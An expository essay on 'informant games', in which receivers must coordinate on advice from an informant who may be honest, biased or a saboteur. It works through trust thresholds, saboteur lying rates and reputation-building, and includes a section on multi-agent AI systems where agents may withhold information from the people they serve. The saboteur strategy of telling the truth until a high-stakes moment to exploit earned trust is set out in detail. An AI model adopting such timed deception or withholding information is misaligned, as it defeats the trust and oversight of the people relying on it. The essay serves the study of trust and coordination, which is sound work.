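# Informant games with hidden motives: testing whether a group over-trusts an informant of unknown type

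## What an informant game is and what it tests

An informant game is a way to study trust in a group. One player, the informant, knows a fact that the other players, the receivers, need. The receivers hear what the informant tells them but cannot check it. They then have to act, and they earn the full reward only if they act together. They do not know whether the informant wants them to succeed. An experimenter can run the game with people or AI systems and compare how much the receivers rely on the advice with how much reliance the odds and payoffs justify. The experimenter can also observe whether suspicion, once it arises, breaks up a group that would have done well by staying together. "Informant game" is only a descriptive label, and economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied parts of the design under other names.

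### Five receivers and two sites

In a small version of the game, five receivers each choose to travel to a north site, travel to a south site, or stay at home. A coin toss decides which site is good. The good site pays well if all five receivers go there, and nothing otherwise. The bad site always pays nothing, and staying at home pays a modest sum regardless of what the others do.

The informant, who has seen the coin, names one site once, and all five receivers hear it. The receivers then choose privately and at the same time, without being able to confer. An honest informant names the good site. A saboteur, who gains when the receivers fail, may name either site. The experimenter tells the receivers how likely each type of informant is, but not which type they have.

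The *state* is the fact about the world that the receivers lack, here which site is good. The informant's *type* is its hidden motive. The informant may be honest, a saboteur, or biased towards one action, like a man who owns the inn at the north site and recommends north whatever the coin showed. The *prior* is the probability, before anyone speaks, that the informant is honest. Economists often use "type" more broadly. Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) uses it for whatever the sender privately knows, which would combine the site and the motive into one variable. Keeping them separate is useful because the receivers want to know the site and care about the motive only because it affects how they should interpret the message.

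That message is *cheap talk*, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. It can still change what everybody earns, because listeners act on it, and a speaker who shares their interests loses by misleading them. In their example, an employer, Rayco, must give Sally either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two equally likely. If Sally is happiest in the job that fits her, she tells the truth and Rayco can believe her. If she instead wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, Rayco learns nothing from her claim to high ability, since she would make it either way.

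The honest informant resembles the Sally who wants a job that fits, and the innkeeper resembles the Sally who wants the better-paid job whether or not it fits. A saboteur goes further and wants the receivers to believe the opposite of the truth. Most of the game's difficulty comes from the receivers not knowing the informant's type. If they knew it, they could use the theory to work out fairly quickly what to do with the message.

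A player's *best response* is the choice with the highest average payoff, given what the player expects everyone else to do. When every player's strategy is a best response to all the others, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, and game theorists call the combination a *Nash equilibrium*, or just an *equilibrium*. An equilibrium need not be sensible or likely. Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores the speaker, who therefore loses nothing by sending random messages. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd when two people share a language and want the same thing. In their account, real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Their impression is that people seem to question one another's statements less than game theory suggests they should. An informant game is a way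 to measure how far that impression is true.

### The stag hunt inside the game

Even if everybody knew the informant was honest, the five would still have a problem, because each of them needs the other four to make the trip.

This is the problem of the stag hunt. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, takes from Rousseau the story of hunters who can catch a deer if they all keep to their posts, but any of them may be tempted away by a passing hare. In Skyrms's version with two hunters, each gets a payoff of 4 if they hunt stag together. Hunting hare gives a payoff of 3 whatever the other hunter does, and hunting stag alone gives 0. The game has two equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p*, his expected payoff from hunting stag is 4*p*, which is more than 3 only if *p* is above 3/4. At even odds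 the expected payoff is 2, so a cautious hunter hunts hare. Skyrms concludes that rational players can reach the better equilibrium, but "they need a measure of trust to do so".

Larger groups need more trust. Skyrms cites Hume's remark that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow while a thousand never could. Suppose the payoffs stay the same and each of the other hunters is 90% likely to keep his post, independently of the rest. With one partner, that is above the 3/4 needed to make the stag the better choice. With four partners, all of whom the hunt requires, the chance that everyone keeps his post is 0.9 to the fourth power, about 66%, so the hare is the better choice. Each of the four would have to be about 93% reliable for the stag to be worth hunting.

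The five receivers are in this position, with the good site as the stag and home as the hare. When the informant names a site as good, this also gives them a common place to meet. A receiver who is certain that the informant is honest may still do best to stay at home if she expects one of the others to have doubts. A group's choices are therefore harder to interpret than a single listener's, because a receiver's decision to stay at home does not on its own show whether she doubted the informant or the other receivers.

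### Over-trust, under-trust and miscoordination

Each set of payoffs has a *trust threshold*, the lowest probability of a true report at which following the report has at least as high an expected payoff as the safe action. Over-trust means following a report when its probability of being true is below the threshold, and under-trust means choosing the safe action when that probability is above it.

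Over-trust means following advice when the probability that it is true is below the threshold. Suppose the experimenter has told the five receivers that most informants in the pool are saboteurs, who can be expected to lie. The informant confidently says "north", and all five go north and find nothing. Their decision was a mistake given what they knew at the time, so it would still have been over-trust if the informant had been one of the few honest ones and the advice had made them rich.

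Under-trust is refusing advice whose probability of being true is above the threshold. Suppose nearly all the informants in the pool are honest and staying home pays little. The informant says "north", but all five players stay home because each remembers being cheated in an earlier game. Each collects the modest sum but misses the reward they could have had by going north. A tally of successful deceptions would not show this loss, because nobody deceived them.

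Miscoordination is a loss that arises because the receivers choose different actions, and it can happen whether the informant's advice is true or false. For example, the informant says "north". Three receivers believe it and go north, while two take the informant for a liar and go south. Nobody is paid, whichever site is good. If four receivers go to the good site and one stays home, the four who travelled are not paid either.

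A group can therefore fail with an honest informant, either by staying at home together or by splitting up. It can also succeed with a dishonest one. The innkeeper who always recommends north is right whenever the coin toss makes north the good site. A saboteur may tell the truth now to be believed later. If a saboteur always names the bad site, receivers who realise this can go to the other one, so the saboteur is as useful to them as an honest informant.

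Farrell and Rabin describe an equilibrium of this reversed sort, in which Sally says "low" when her ability is high and the employer, Rayco, reads her correctly. (They compare it to an American in Greece, where the word for "yes" sounds like "no".) Sally and Rayco want the same outcome in that example, so neither has a reason to change what the messages mean. But a saboteur that notices the receivers travelling to whichever site it did not name gains by naming the good one. Receivers may win a round by reading the message backwards, but they can't count on it for long against a saboteur that adapts.

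An experimenter who records only wins and losses will mistake some reckless groups for wise ones and some sensible groups for gullible ones. The experimenter also needs to record what each receiver chose and the odds at the time.

### Where the design comes from

The informant and the message come from sender-receiver games. In Sobel's basic version, a sender learns something and sends a signal to a receiver who has only a prior, and the game ends when the receiver acts. A model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, which Farrell and Rabin retell with Sally, shows how motives limit what words can convey. Sally's ability lies on a continuous scale, and she wants the employer to think it is somewhat higher than it is. If she wants to exaggerate only a little, she can still credibly give a rough indication of her ability, though never an exact one. The more she wants to exaggerate, the vaguer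 her words must be to remain believable. The basic game has only one receiver, who can believe too much or too little but has no one else to coordinate a meeting with. Sobel notes that new issues arise when there are many decision makers or the interaction repeats.

The meeting place in an informant game comes from coordination games in which players send messages before play. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Susan and Roberto work in the same building and want to eat together in a town with several restaurants. If Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2", Roberto can believe her because she would want him to think so only if it were true, and because, if he does think so, she has every reason to go there. But her message is about her intentions. No fact about the restaurants is in doubt, and neither wants the other to eat alone.

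In the game theorist Robert Aumann's version of the stag hunt, which Farrell and Rabin also discuss, the hunters can have a motive to mislead each other. Two hunters get 9 each from a joint stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts rabbits, he gets 8, because he has no competition, and the other gets 0. Each hunter therefore gains if the other hunts stag, whatever he plans to do himself, so a promise to hunt stag is worth making even for someone who will break it. Aumann concluded that such a promise is not credible; Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would help a good deal anyway. The extra 1 for hunting rabbits alone is enough to create this motive, so even small changes in payoffs matter when designing an informant game. In the five-receiver game, home pays the same whatever the others do, as hare does in Skyrms's stag hunt, so no receiver profits by luring the rest outdoors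 and only the informant has a motive to mislead. If home paid more when the others travelled, the test would mix distrust of the informant with distrust among the receivers.

Some economists have studied private information and coordination together. In Hagenbach and Koessler (2009), each player wants to act close to what the others do and also close to a state of nature. Before acting, the players decide, in a round of cheap talk, to whom they reveal what they know. They differ in how close to the state they want to be, but unlike a saboteur, they all want to be near the others.

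The saboteur comes from hidden-role games, such as the party game Werewolf. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden-Role Games*, define these as games that randomly split the players into two teams with opposite interests, where only one team knows who is on which side. The uninformed team is usually the majority. One of their examples is a proposed chess experiment in which a player takes suggestions from two advisers, one of whom wants the player to lose. This is close to an informant game, except that the chess player decides alone.

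The general definition makes the roles secret, but it does not require that anybody know a further fact the group needs. The solution that Carminati and colleagues propose also assumes good teamwork. It is the uninformed team's best joint strategy against opponents who know that strategy and respond as damagingly as they can. They reject the ordinary Nash equilibrium partly because it would allow a team to get stuck in a poor outcome that no member can improve alone. This seems right for working out the best a group could do. But five receivers sitting at home are stuck in exactly that way, and a test of how actual groups behave has to allow for such outcomes.

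### Why it matters for groups of AI agents

Systems of several AI agents have much of this structure even when no one designed them as games. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list information asymmetries among the main factors that lead such systems to fail. An information asymmetry, as they define it, exists when interacting agents have different levels of information relevant to a joint action. Their example is the used-car market, where the seller knows the car's condition and the buyer does not. A good car may go unsold because the buyer cannot rely on the seller's word that it is sound. They argue that information is a strategic asset, so a selfish party has reason to guard it, and the asymmetry can block a deal even when both sides would be better off sharing what they know. The results include lost trades, effort spent on deceiving and on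 detecting deceit, and fees for independent inspectors.

The buyer who walks away from a good car may have been right to refuse, given the odds she faced. Similarly, some of a group's losses with an honest informant come from being unable to check what the informant says. A refusal counts as under-trust only if the odds were above the trust threshold.

Hammond and colleagues also describe an easy case, in which agents share a goal and can communicate. These agents may coordinate by having one announce what it will do while the rest follow, because the leader has no incentive to lie and the followers have none to deviate. In an informant game, one agent still makes an announcement, but the others can't be sure of its incentives. Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" for any shortfall among agents with the same objective, which would cover five receivers who all wrongly stay at home.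 The narrower sense, a loss from choosing different actions, is more useful in a test because the five receivers' mistake can then be counted separately as under-trust.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Information Asymmetries and Transparency*, a call for research proposals, distinguishes strategic uncertainty (about what other agents will do) from structural uncertainty (about the private information they hold). Each of the five receivers faces structural uncertainty about the site and the informant's motive, and strategic uncertainty about whether the other four will travel.

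Recent papers describe the structural kind in working systems. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), a planning agent hands part of a contract review to another agent that it found in a registry. That agent advertises the right skill but runs on a smaller, cheaper model. The model writes fluent legal prose but doesn't reliably track which party indemnifies the other. The planning agent can't find out how good the other agent is by asking it. Testing is expensive, and the results soon go out of date because the provider can swap the model without changing the advertisement. The provider is more like the innkeeper than a saboteur, because it wants the business and has no stake in the contract going wrong.

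*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes a related difficulty among agents built on language models, which can typically observe one another's actions but not the intentions and private information behind them. The people these agents work for face a similar difficulty. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) assumes that agents obtain information that would be costly for those people to observe, and may then share or withhold it.

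The laboratory game is easier than these settings in one respect, because the experimenter can announce the prior over informant types. Standard models of how an informed sender influences a receiver also assume that the receiver knows the distribution of sender types. Hammond and colleagues point out that this may be impossible when the sender is an advanced AI agent that others can query but cannot inspect.

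## Calculating how much trust is warranted in one round

To show that a group trusts an informant too much, we need a figure for how much trust is warranted, which depends on the payoffs. Suppose each receiver who travels to the good site earns 4 if at least three of the five go there. Receivers who travel to a bad site, or to the good site with too few others, earn 0, and those who stay at home earn 2. A harder variant, described below, requires all five to travel. Because there is only one round, a saboteur has no reason to build a reputation by telling the truth.

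### If everyone follows the informant

Let *p* be the prior probability that the informant is honest, and assume for now that saboteurs always name the bad site. A report is then true exactly when the informant is honest. If a receiver is sure that the others will follow the report and she follows it too, she earns 4 if it is true and 0 if it is false, for an average of 4*p*. Staying at home earns her 2. Following is at least as good as staying at home when 4*p* ≥ 2, so the trust threshold is 0.5. With other payoffs, the threshold is the safe payoff divided by the prize.

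A group loses more by choosing wrongly when the share of honest informants is further from the threshold. If 30% of informants are honest, a group that follows earns 1.2 each on average, 0.8 less than it would earn at home. If 70% are honest, a group that stays at home earns 0.8 less each than it would earn on average by following. At 48%, following earns only 0.08 less on average than staying at home, so it would be harsh to call a group gullible for following.

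These calculations treat a gamble as worth its average payoff, but many people value it at less. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, offered students a choice between a safe sum and a lottery that paid €15 with probability 2/3. The lottery was worth €10 on average, but students in Frankfurt typically preferred it only to safe sums of up to about €7.50. Since €7.50 is half the prize, just as 2 is half of 4, a receiver with the same attitude to risk would want the report to have about a 2/3 chance of being true before she left home. If she refuses advice that is 60% likely to be true, she may be showing ordinary caution about gambles rather than special suspicion of the informant. The calculations below keep to averages, but a designer could use a lottery like this one to find each receiver's personal threshold.

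### Doubt about the other receivers

A receiver who believes the informant still needs company. Suppose she thinks that each of the other four will follow the report with probability *q*, independently of the rest. She needs at least two of them. The chance of that, S(*q*), is one minus the chance that none or only one of them follows:

S(*q*) = 1 − (1 − *q*)⁴ − 4*q*(1 − *q*)³

A player who follows the report now earns 4 only if the report is true and enough others come, so the condition for following becomes 4*p*S(*q*) ≥ 2. This raises the trust threshold from 0.5 to 0.5/S(*q*).

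If *q* is 0.7, S(*q*) is about 0.92 and the threshold is about 0.55. Mild doubt about the others barely raises the threshold, because the group can still succeed if two of them stay at home. If *q* is 0.5, S(*q*) falls to 0.69 and the threshold rises to about 0.73. Once *q* drops below about 0.39, she should stay at home even if she knows that the informant is honest.

When the trip needs all five, S(*q*) is *q*⁴, and the threshold rises much faster as *q* falls. At *q* = 0.9 it is about 0.76. At *q* = 0.7 the chance that all four others come is only 0.24, so even a report that is certain to be true is worth only 0.96 on average, and no prior is high enough. No informant is worth listening to unless each of the others is at least 84% likely to follow.

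| Chance that each other receiver follows | Threshold if three of five must go | Threshold if all five must go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | none is high enough |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | none is high enough |
| 0.3 | none is high enough | none is high enough |

A receiver can rationally refuse good advice because she distrusts her peers. Suppose 70% of informants are honest and three travellers are enough. A receiver who gives each of the others an even chance of following expects 4 × 0.7 × 0.69, or about 1.9, from the trip, which is less than she would get by staying home. An observer who compares her choice with the simple threshold of 0.5 will record under-trust, even though her own threshold was 0.73 and she may have judged the informant perfectly. An informant in this game must convince receivers both that conditions are favourable and that others will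 take the advice. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, call a leader's ability to do this "social credibility".

The threshold also depends on the assumption that the others decide independently. Suppose the other four always act alike, as receivers running on the same language model might, and follow with probability 0.7. The chance that enough others will travel is then 0.7 whether the trip needs three travellers or five, and the threshold is about 0.71 in both cases. This is higher than the three-traveller threshold under independent choices. In the five-traveller game, following can now be worthwhile, which it never was when the others chose independently.

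Game theory does not determine *q*, because travelling together and staying at home together are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt. A designer therefore has to measure the receivers' expectations or assume something about them.

Heinemann and colleagues studied this problem with almost the same payoffs and no informant. Players in groups of four, seven or ten chose between a safe sum and an option that paid €15 if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. From these choices, the researchers calculated how often a randomly drawn group would succeed. With a safe sum of €7.50, groups would succeed at least 95% of the time if each player needed a third of the others to join her, and at most 7% of the time if she needed all of them. In groups of seven where a player needed two-thirds of the others, the success rate was 13% for players in Frankfurt, 68% for players at a meeting in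 Cologne and 83% for students in Barcelona. The three-of-five rule requires half of the others, so its success rate may also depend heavily on who the players are.

Players also misjudged their chances of success. The researchers estimated that 70% of players overestimated the chance when everyone had to join, and 46% underestimated it when a third of the others was enough. In an informant game that needs all five travellers, people may therefore make reckless trips even when they judge the informant correctly, because they overestimate how likely the others are to join.

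Heinemann and colleagues also compared simple rules for a player who has no idea what the others will do. One rule treats every possible number of companions as equally likely. It would have beaten the other rules they considered for most of the players in Frankfurt and Cologne, but not for most of those in Barcelona. In the five-receiver game, the rule gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 companions a chance of 1/5 each, so the chance of at least two is 3/5 and the threshold is 0.83. If the trip needs all five receivers, the chance of enough companions is only 1/5 and she should stay at home.

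A larger group can be easier or harder to coordinate, depending on whether the number needed grows with it. Suppose there are ten receivers and each follows with probability 0.5. If the trip still needs only three, at least two of the other nine will almost certainly come, and the threshold is about 0.51. If it needs six, the same share as three of five, the chance that at least five of the other nine come is 0.5, so following is worthwhile only if the informant is certain to be honest. In the experiments, players' willingness to join hardly changed with group size when the required share stayed the same, even though larger groups were often less likely to succeed.

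### What a strategic saboteur does

Always lying is a bad plan for a saboteur when *p* is below 0.5, because the receivers can then gain by going to the site that the informant did not name. If *p* is 0.3 and all the receivers do this, they earn 2.8 on average, which is more than they would get by following the report or staying at home. Always naming the good site is also a bad plan, because every report would then be true and the receivers would do well to follow it.

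The saboteur's solution is to lie just often enough that the report tells the receivers nothing. If a saboteur lies with probability *l*, a report is false with probability (1 − *p*)*l*. Each site is good half the time anyway, so the report is worthless when that probability is 1/2. This gives

*l* = 1/(2(1 − *p*))

With *p* = 0.3, the saboteur lies about 71% of the time. Out of 100 informants, 30 are honest and tell the truth, 20 are saboteurs who tell the truth, and 50 are saboteurs who lie. Half the reports are true, so the receivers would be just as accurate if they tossed a coin, even though the honest informants know the site and name it.

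At *p* = 0.5, the formula gives a lying probability of 1. When *p* is above 0.5, more than half the reports are true even if saboteurs always lie, so the receivers have no reason to reverse them. Saboteurs who expect the receivers to follow the reports will therefore lie every time, and the threshold calculation based on 4*p* still holds.

This is a hidden-motive version of the babbling equilibrium. The honest informants keep telling the truth, so the saboteurs have to lie often enough to cancel out the honest reports, which they can do only if they make up at least half of the pool.

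Deori and Kulkarni (2024), in *Informativeness and Trust in Bayesian Persuasion*, prove a more general limit on deception. They assume that the receiver tries only to identify the true state, that all states are equally likely, and that the sender commits in advance to a rule for choosing signals. The receiver must then choose each answer at least as often when it is right as when any particular other answer is right. With two sites and no option of staying at home, these requirements, which they call "trust constraints", mean that receivers are right at least half the time whichever site they choose.

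The definition of over-trust depends on how saboteurs behave. At *p* = 0.3, a group that follows the informant earns 1.2 each if saboteurs always lie. If they lie only 71% of the time, the group earns 2 each, the same as if it had stayed at home. The group is still exposed, because a saboteur that learned of its habit would go back to lying every time. If the designer programs saboteurs to always lie and tells the receivers so, the best joint action at this prior is to go to the site the informant did not name. A group that stays at home then avoids being misled but ignores useful information.

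Human saboteurs may not lie as often as their payoffs suggest. In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh (2017) assume, based on previous experiments, that experts differ in how much they dislike lying. If a fifth of the saboteurs in an informant game dislike lying too much to do it, a pool with only 40% honest informants still gives true reports 52% of the time. That is above the threshold for following them, even though most of the informants are saboteurs.

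### Informants with a favourite site

The innkeeper, who recommends north whatever the coin showed, does much less damage than a saboteur. Suppose the informant is honest with probability *p* and otherwise an innkeeper. Both kinds say "north" when north is good, but only the innkeeper says it when south is good. A recommendation of north is therefore correct with probability 1/(2 − *p*), and a recommendation of south is certainly correct, because only an honest informant makes it.

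With *p* = 0.3, a report of "north" is true 59% of the time. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so a group that is sure of its members should follow the report, even though 70% of its informants have a corrupt motive. If those informants were instead saboteurs who always lied, only 30% of reports would be true. To decide whether to trust a report, the receivers therefore need to know the prior, what the dishonest informants want, and which site this informant has named.

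Chung and Harbaugh examine a biased expert who chooses when to lie. The expert knows which of two actions, A or B, is better for a decision maker, who may also walk away and leave the expert with nothing. If the expert earns more from A, it is tempted to recommend A too often, but the decision maker then accepts that recommendation less often. In the simplest version of their model, the expert lies up to the point where both recommendations pay equally well. If A and B are equally valuable when good and A pays the expert 50% more than B, the expert recommends A in half the cases where B is better. A recommendation of A is then right two-thirds of the time. If A pays twice as much as B, the expert always recommends A, like the innkeeper.

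The way an honest informant is paid can also give them a reason to mislead. In Chung and Harbaugh's game, an unbiased expert earns the same from either action but loses if the decision maker walks away. When the decision maker suspects a bias towards A, this expert can do better by recommending B even when A is the better action. Chung and Harbaugh observed this effect in their experiment, and the decision makers did not seem to discount such recommendations enough. A designer who pays the "honest" informant for every trip, successful or not, could create the same incentive. Paying only for successful trips avoids it.

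A milder bias can lead an informant to give vague reports instead of false ones, as it did when Sally wanted to exaggerate her ability, but this requires more than two possible states. In Crawford and Sobel (1982), *Strategic Information Transmission*, the sender knows a point on a scale and in effect reports only which of several intervals contains it. For example, suppose the good spot lies somewhere along a one-kilometre road, with every point equally likely. The receivers want to stop as close to it as possible, and the informant wants them to stop 100 metres beyond it. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between where the receivers stop and where that side wants them to stop.

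If the receivers took exact distances at face value, the informant would add 100 metres to each. They would learn to subtract 100, it would add more, and so on. Exact reports therefore cannot last. But the informant can credibly say "near" for the first 300 metres and "far" for the rest. Receivers who hear "near" go to the middle of that stretch, at 150 metres, and those who hear "far" go to 650. If the good spot is exactly at 300, the informant wants them at 400, halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the words. It prefers "near" for any closer spot and "far" for any more distant one. Neither word is a lie, though "far" covers more than twice as much road.

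The informant could use five categories with a bias of 20 metres and three with a bias of 50 metres, but it can convey nothing at 250 metres or more. Sobel notes that the most informative equilibrium always exists alongside equilibria with fewer categories, down to a single category that conveys nothing. Under an extra assumption that holds in the leading examples, both sides do better on average with more categories. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but they supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands.

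A test with only two sites can't show this graded loss of detail. A row of ten sites would work better for studying an informant who shares most of the group's interests. The mistake to test for would then be reading a vague or slanted report too precisely.

### How a small loss of credibility can end an informant's influence

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the message loses categories one at a time as the speaker's bias grows. Doubt about whether the speaker is free to tell the truth can have a more sudden effect. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) illustrates this with a head of state who wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is good or bad with equal probability. The firm invests 2 if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, 0 if it is at least 75% sure it is bad, and 1 otherwise.

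The leader publicly commissions a report from the central bank and specifies how to produce it. The bank's credibility is the probability that it is independent and reports as announced. If it is not independent, the leader secretly chooses the message. The firm cannot tell whether the bank is independent.

With full credibility, the leader does best with a deliberately imprecise report, which leaves the firm 75% sure of a good economy after good news and 25% sure after bad news. The firm then invests 1.5 on average. If credibility is 2/3, the firm would no longer trust good news from that report enough to make a large investment, so the leader commissions a completely accurate one. An independent bank announces good news only when the economy is good, while the leader always announces good news when she interferes. Out of every six cases, three are good economies with good news, one is a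 bad economy with good news, and two are bad economies with bad news. Good news is therefore right three times out of four, just enough for the firm to make the large investment. The firm invests 4/3 on average.

If credibility then falls to 65%, good news is right only 74% of the time, so the firm won't make the large investment. The leader has no way to make the report more accurate, and the best she can get is the small investment the firm would have made without a report. Credibility can fall from 100% to 75% without reducing the average investment she gets. The further fall to 2/3 reduces it by only 1/6 of a unit, but the next slight fall reduces it by 1/3 of a unit.

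Moderate mistrust can even help the listener. The firm's average profit rises from 1/4 with a fully credible bank to 1/3 at a credibility of 2/3, because the leader has to offer a more accurate report to be believed. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that the sender's payoff drops suddenly at some prior and some level of credibility whenever there is a real conflict of interest, meaning that in some state the truth would not get the sender its best outcome. Such drops rarely occur at full credibility, so a tiny doubt about a fully trusted source usually does little harm.

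The informant game can have the same break, with the innkeeper in the leader's place. If home pays 3, the trust threshold rises to 0.75. A recommendation to go north is true with probability 1/(2 − *p*), which reaches 0.75 when the prior *p* is 2/3. A group whose members trust each other never goes north if the prior is just below 2/3, but if it is just above, the group goes north every time it hears "north", which is about two-thirds of the time. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023) gives a general formula for such a cut-off in a two-state game between a client and an expert who both diagnoses a problem and sells the treatment. In this game's terms, if north is good with probability *r* and the trust threshold is *t*, the prior must be at least (*t* − *r*)/(*t*(1 − *r*)). With *r* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.75, this again gives 2/3. If north were good 60% of the time, a prior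 of 0.5 would be enough. Below the cut-off, the expert in Hu and Lei's model gains no more than it could from cheap talk.

These models have a single listener, but in a group, doubts about the informant and doubts about the other receivers can reinforce each other. The earlier example had a safe payoff of 2, three travellers and a pool of always-lying saboteurs with a prior of 0.6. A receiver who thinks each of the others is 70% likely to follow has a threshold of 0.55, so she goes. If a rumour about the informant leaves the true odds unchanged but makes her think the others are only 50% likely to follow, her threshold rises to 0.73 and she stays at home. The rumour can keep the whole group at home even if no member believes it.

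### Choosing the numbers for a test

The prior determines which mistake a group can make. With a threshold of 0.5, a group can over-trust when the prior is 0.3 and under-trust when it is 0.7, so a test needs some rounds of each. The designer learns little from priors close to the threshold, because either choice is nearly optimal. At priors below 0.5, the designer must also specify whether the saboteurs always lie or adapt to what they expect the receivers to do.

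A safe payoff of 2 equals what a group would earn on average by travelling together to a site chosen at random, so staying at home is no better than agreeing to follow a worthless message. With a safe payoff of 1, following the message would be better than staying at home. With 3, staying at home is clearly better, and receivers have no reason to reverse the reports of always-lying saboteurs unless the prior is below 0.25. At a prior of 0.3, for example, following earns 1.2, going to the other site earns 2.8 and staying at home earns 3. The higher safe payoff makes over-trust easier to identify, but it also means receivers must be more confident that the others will travel. If each of the others follows with probability 0.7 and three must travel, the threshold for following is about 0.82.

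How far the test measures trust among the receivers depends on the number of travellers needed. If one is enough, a receiver's payoff doesn't depend on the other receivers, and her choice reflects only her view of the informant and her taste for risk. Running the game with the same priors but requiring one, three or five travellers would show how much of a group's caution comes from its members' doubts about each other. Some people may also dislike depending on others more than they dislike a lottery with the same odds. *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to separate this attitude from attitudes to ordinary risk and to unknown odds, using a stag hunt as one of its games.

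Telling the receivers the prior makes their choices much easier to judge. Chung and Harbaugh gave their subjects common knowledge of the payoff distribution. They contrast this with earlier deception experiments in which nobody told the decision maker that the two sides' interests were opposed. Players there could hold very different beliefs about each other's motives, which made their strategies hard to infer. In a group, it helps to announce the prior to everyone together, because a receiver who knows it but thinks the others don't may still expect them to stay at home.

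A designer may have good reason to withhold the prior, because people outside the laboratory seldom know it, but must then state the benchmark for over-trust. Suppose 30% of informants are honest, the saboteurs always lie, and the receivers, who have been told nothing, believe that 80% are honest. They follow, expecting 3.2, and earn 1.2 on average. They over-trusted relative to the true share of honest informants, but given their beliefs they chose correctly, and their only mistake was the initial estimate. To use the receivers' own beliefs as the benchmark, the designer has to ask for them before the informant speaks.

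## How an informant earns trust and uses it over repeated rounds

In a single round, receivers can judge an informant only by the prior and the payoffs. If the same informant advises them again, and they learn after each round which site was good, they can also use its record. The informant's *reputation* is how strongly they believe it is honest, given that record. A saboteur can build a good reputation by telling the truth, as an honest informant does, and then lie once it gains more from the lie than from keeping the receivers' trust.

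Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled an agent who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. People become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. This can support long relationships without binding contracts, but at some point an agent may benefit from exploiting the trust it has earned. A saboteur should therefore tell the truth while the stakes are low and lie when they are high.

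Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) recount in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* how German counter-intelligence captured radio operators of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, during the Second World War and kept transmitting to Moscow. The Germans included accurate, important intelligence, presumably to keep Moscow's trust until a decisive moment. The plan did not quite succeed, because the network's captured leader warned Moscow.

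### A saboteur with two rounds to play

Suppose the informant advises the group twice, with a stake of 1 in the first round and 5 in the second. For now, the five receivers act as a single player and can either follow the report or stay at home. The first round has the same payoffs as the one-round game (4, 0 and 2), and the second round's payoffs are five times as large, so the trust threshold is 0.5 in both rounds. A saboteur gains the stake if the group goes to the bad site, loses it if the group goes to the good site, and gets 0 if the group stays at home.

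Honest informants always tell the truth, so one lie exposes a saboteur, and the group then stays at home. If the group follows the first report, a saboteur that lies gains 1 and can expect nothing more. A saboteur that tells the truth loses 1 and hopes to gain 5 later. Waiting therefore leaves it 2 worse off in the first round than lying would. It waits only if the second stake is more than twice the first.

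Now suppose the prior is 0.4. If every saboteur waited, a true first report would carry no information about the informant's type, so the informant's reputation would stay at 0.4. The group would then stay at home in round two, and the saboteurs would have lost 1 without gaining anything. But if every saboteur lied in round one, a true first report would prove that the informant was honest, and any saboteur could do better by waiting. In equilibrium, saboteurs must therefore mix the two plans.

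Let *l* be the probability that a saboteur lies in round one. After a true report, the informant's reputation is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6(1 − *l*))

In round two a saboteur always lies, because it has no later round in which its reputation matters, so the report is true exactly when the informant is honest. The group is willing to follow the report sometimes and stay at home at other times only if the informant's reputation is exactly 0.5, which requires 0.6(1 − *l*) = 0.4, so *l* is 1/3.

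The group's behaviour must also make the saboteur indifferent between lying at once and waiting. Lying at once earns it 1. Waiting earns −1 + 5*f*, where *f* is the probability that the group follows in round two. The two payoffs are equal when *f* is 0.4.

Out of 100 informants, 40 are honest, 20 are saboteurs who lie in round one, and 40 are saboteurs who wait until a later round to lie. The first report is true 80% of the time, so the group should follow it. Among the 80 informants whose first report is true, only half are honest.

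The prior and the threshold determine how often saboteurs lie early, and the stakes determine how often the group follows later. If the second stake rose to 10, saboteurs would still lie in round one a third of the time, but the group would follow in round two with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4. So a cautious group should become harder to persuade as the stakes rise, even when the informant's record is the same.

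Repetition helps this group in the first round, where it earns 3.2 per member on average instead of the 2 it would get at home, because most saboteurs are still telling the truth to gain trust. In the second round it does no better than at home. If the group always followed the informant after a true first report, it would lose nothing as long as saboteurs kept lying in the first round a third of the time. But saboteurs that learned this would all wait until the second round to lie, and the group would then earn 8 per member on average in that round instead of the 10 it would get at home.

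If the prior probability that the informant is honest is 0.6, the group should follow the advice both times, even though every saboteur waits until the high-stakes round to mislead it. The group will still go to the bad site in 40% of the high-stakes rounds, but this doesn't mean it trusted the informant too much.

Five receivers who decide separately would find it hard to follow the informant as a group with probability 0.4. If each followed independently with that probability, about 60% of the time only one or two would set out, too few for a trip that needs three. They would need a shared signal, such as a public coin toss, to act together.

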